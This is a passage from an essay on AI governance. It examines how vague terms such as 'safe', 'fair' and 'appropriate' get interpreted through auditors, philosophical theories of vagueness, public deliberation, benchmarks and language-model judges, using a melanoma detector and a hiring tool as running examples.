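American companies are working in a different order, with the deadline for hiring auditors set before the deadline for standards. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, under voluntary commitments to the White House. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Under the American timetable, the auditors are due a month before the standards. The EU postponed its duties partly because standards were missing, which avoids punishing companies for breaking a rule that nobody has explained, but leaves people without that protection for longer. The American timetable starts the checks sooner, but until the standards arrive, the auditors and the companies that pay them will have to decide what counts as adequate control, and their early habits could easily end up in the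 standards. Because the commitments are voluntary, courts are less likely to correct a convenient reading.

### Three views of vagueness and three remedies

Dobbe and colleagues think that neither drafting nor mathematics can settle what vague terms mean. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that three groups of researchers have each adopted a philosophical view of vagueness and a matching remedy, mostly without reflection.

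| View of vagueness | What it holds, in their account | Attitude to values | Favoured remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicism | A sharp boundary exists, but we don't know where | There is a best choice, and we are uncertain about it | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | The world itself doesn't supply one correct boundary | Values are many and have no common measure | Refuse the system |
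| Semantic indeterminism | Boundaries depend on how a community uses the word | Concepts are fuzzy | Use tools that make outcomes more equal |

They find each remedy incomplete. A developer can't learn preferences from behaviour that is hard to observe, and observing it may require surveillance. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it's unclear whether it can lead to a better one. Even with fairness tools, somebody still has to decide what fairness requires.

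These criticisms are good ones. The links between the columns are much weaker.

On Williamson's epistemicist account of vagueness, nobody can know where a vague term's boundary is. Dobbe and colleagues, however, write that under epistemicism more information may help to reveal the boundary, which makes learning from data look like the natural remedy. If Williamson is right, a study of how millions of people use "safe" might narrow the range but could never show exactly where a chatbot stops being safe. Preference learning deals with a different kind of ignorance. A developer with any theory of vagueness, or none, might use it to find out how many false alarms patients would accept to catch one more melanoma.

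Epistemicism also doesn't imply that, of any two options, one must be better or the two must be equal, although they connect these ideas. If "fairer" has sharp boundaries, then "A is fairer than B", "B is fairer than A" and "A and B are equally fair" are each either true or false, but all three could be false.

The second row has a similar gap. Someone can believe that liberty and safety have no common measure and also that every word has an exact boundary. Believing in many values also doesn't favour refusal in particular. A pluralist might prefer to offer several systems and let people choose. The firmest refusals may come from people who are sure that one value, such as privacy, outweighs the rest.

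Dobbe and colleagues illustrate the third row with ancient peoples who each confidently draw a different line for "heap". This example is closer to context dependence than to vagueness, because nobody in it faces a borderline case. A company can also adopt a fairness tool simply because a customer asked for one.

Dobbe and colleagues speak of an "affinity" between epistemicism and its attitude to values, so they may not intend a strict implication. The table is useful as a rough map of research communities, but it could mislead as a guide to remedies, because we can infer very little from a person's theory of vagueness about how they think the police should use facial recognition, if at all.

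### What deliberation is supposed to add

The paper's main argument can do without the pairings. It says that hard choices, between options that no calculation can rank, come up at every stage of development, so the people affected should have a say at each one. Here are the four stages, with the ranking tool as the example:

| Stage | The choice | For the ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saying what the system is for | Hearing more people, or settling the requirements | Whether to consult unemployed people before writing the specification |
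| Choosing what the model takes in | Leaving out too much, or including the wrong things | Whether the tool sees career breaks |
| Optimising and testing | Meeting the specification, or working well in practice | Whether hitting the target is enough if recruiters then ignore the ranks |
| Putting it to use | Letting people leave, or giving them a say | Whether applicants can ask for a human reader, or help to change the criteria |

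Dobbe and colleagues want to keep open the option of not building the system if people still object after discussion. They call deliberation the goal of AI safety, not just a procedure for reaching it.

That last step is hard to accept. A patient wants the detector to find her melanoma, and a good discussion doesn't help her if the detector is useless. The more modest claim is stronger. Somebody has to decide which groups and benefits count in a formula for fairness, and that decision is more legitimate if the people who live with it helped make it. But an elected parliament or a court could also decide, and has some claim to legitimacy. Once people have decided, they still need a formal definition to record the decision and check that the vendor keeps to it.

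### Whose reading travels?

People in different countries may fill in an open term differently. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, millions of internet users decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The preference for saving young people over old people was noticeably weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. The players chose to take part, and the dilemmas are very artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how any country would regulate cars. But given these differences, it is risky to assume that a panel in one country represents people everywhere.

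Suppose doctors in one country tell the patient first about a serious diagnosis, while doctors in another often speak to the family first. A melanoma app that sends its result only to the patient's phone could seem appropriately transparent in the first country and tactless in the second. National authorities across the EU will all apply the word "appropriate", and until the Court of Justice rules on its meaning, authorities in Lisbon and Helsinki could reasonably read it differently.

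**Benchmark makers.** Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify what makes a benchmark appropriate or who should create and maintain it. If one set of skin photographs became the usual test, the people who assembled it would in effect decide what "appropriate accuracy" means. If they left out photographs of dark skin, the test would not detect poor performance there, and no legislator would have voted for that omission. A shared benchmark is still useful, because without one each vendor can choose its own photographs. The makers' influence is easier to accept if they publish their choices and other people can change them.

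Developers increasingly ask a language model to judge whether another system's answers are "safe" or "fair", which leaves the model to interpret those words. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that such judges can disagree widely about identical answers, but a company that uses only one judge gets a single figure that doesn't show this disagreement.

A consistent judge can hide disagreement that an inconsistent one would reveal. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 borderline answers, and for each of them 60% of experts would say "safe" and 40% "unsafe". If a different expert marks each answer, the report will show about 400 unsafe answers. If a model marks them all and always sides with the majority, the report will show none. The model's result looks cleaner because it applied the same reading of "safe" to every answer. If the model's developer then updates it, that reading may change without anyone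 having decided to change it.

Human judges also settle on readings without announcing them, and other people can at least inspect a written instruction to a model. An assessor could write out two or three defensible readings of "safe", run the model judge with each, and publish the range of results. If 5% of answers are unsafe on every reading and another 30% on only some, people need to decide how to classify the second group.

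### The case against deliberation

Paying 30 people €150 a day to deliberate about a melanoma detector for four days would cost a health service €18,000, plus the cost of staff, experts and a room. That is a small price for a system that will examine a million people, but a vendor that updates its software every month would spend €216,000 a year if each version needed a new panel. Most updates don't raise new questions of value, but deciding which ones do takes judgement, and the vendor saves money if fewer updates need a panel.

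Well-organised groups can also dominate a discussion. Companies and consultancies made up more than half of the European committee on AI standards in the campaign group's count, although the committee works by consensus and hears from many kinds of members. Large firms can pay people to attend every meeting, but someone rejected by a hiring tool usually can't take the day off to attend. Choosing participants by lot makes it harder to pack a panel, but whoever writes the briefing papers can still influence it. A published threshold is harder to manipulate in private.

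Different panels also reach different results. Suppose one town decides that a melanoma detector needs a sensitivity of 95%, because its patients wait months to see a specialist, while another requires only 85%, because everyone there sees a doctor each year. A detector with 90% sensitivity would pass only in the second town. Both decisions may be reasonable, but a vendor can't design for hundreds of towns, and a buyer in a third town learns almost nothing from the label "approved after public deliberation".

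The towns could avoid much of this by measuring detectors the same way, even if each sets its own threshold for accepting them. If both use the same test photographs and report sensitivity for the same groups, the third town can use the figures without adopting either threshold. The towns would still have to agree on the photographs and groups, which also involves value judgments, but they could make those choices once for all detectors and revise them when somebody finds a group the test left out.
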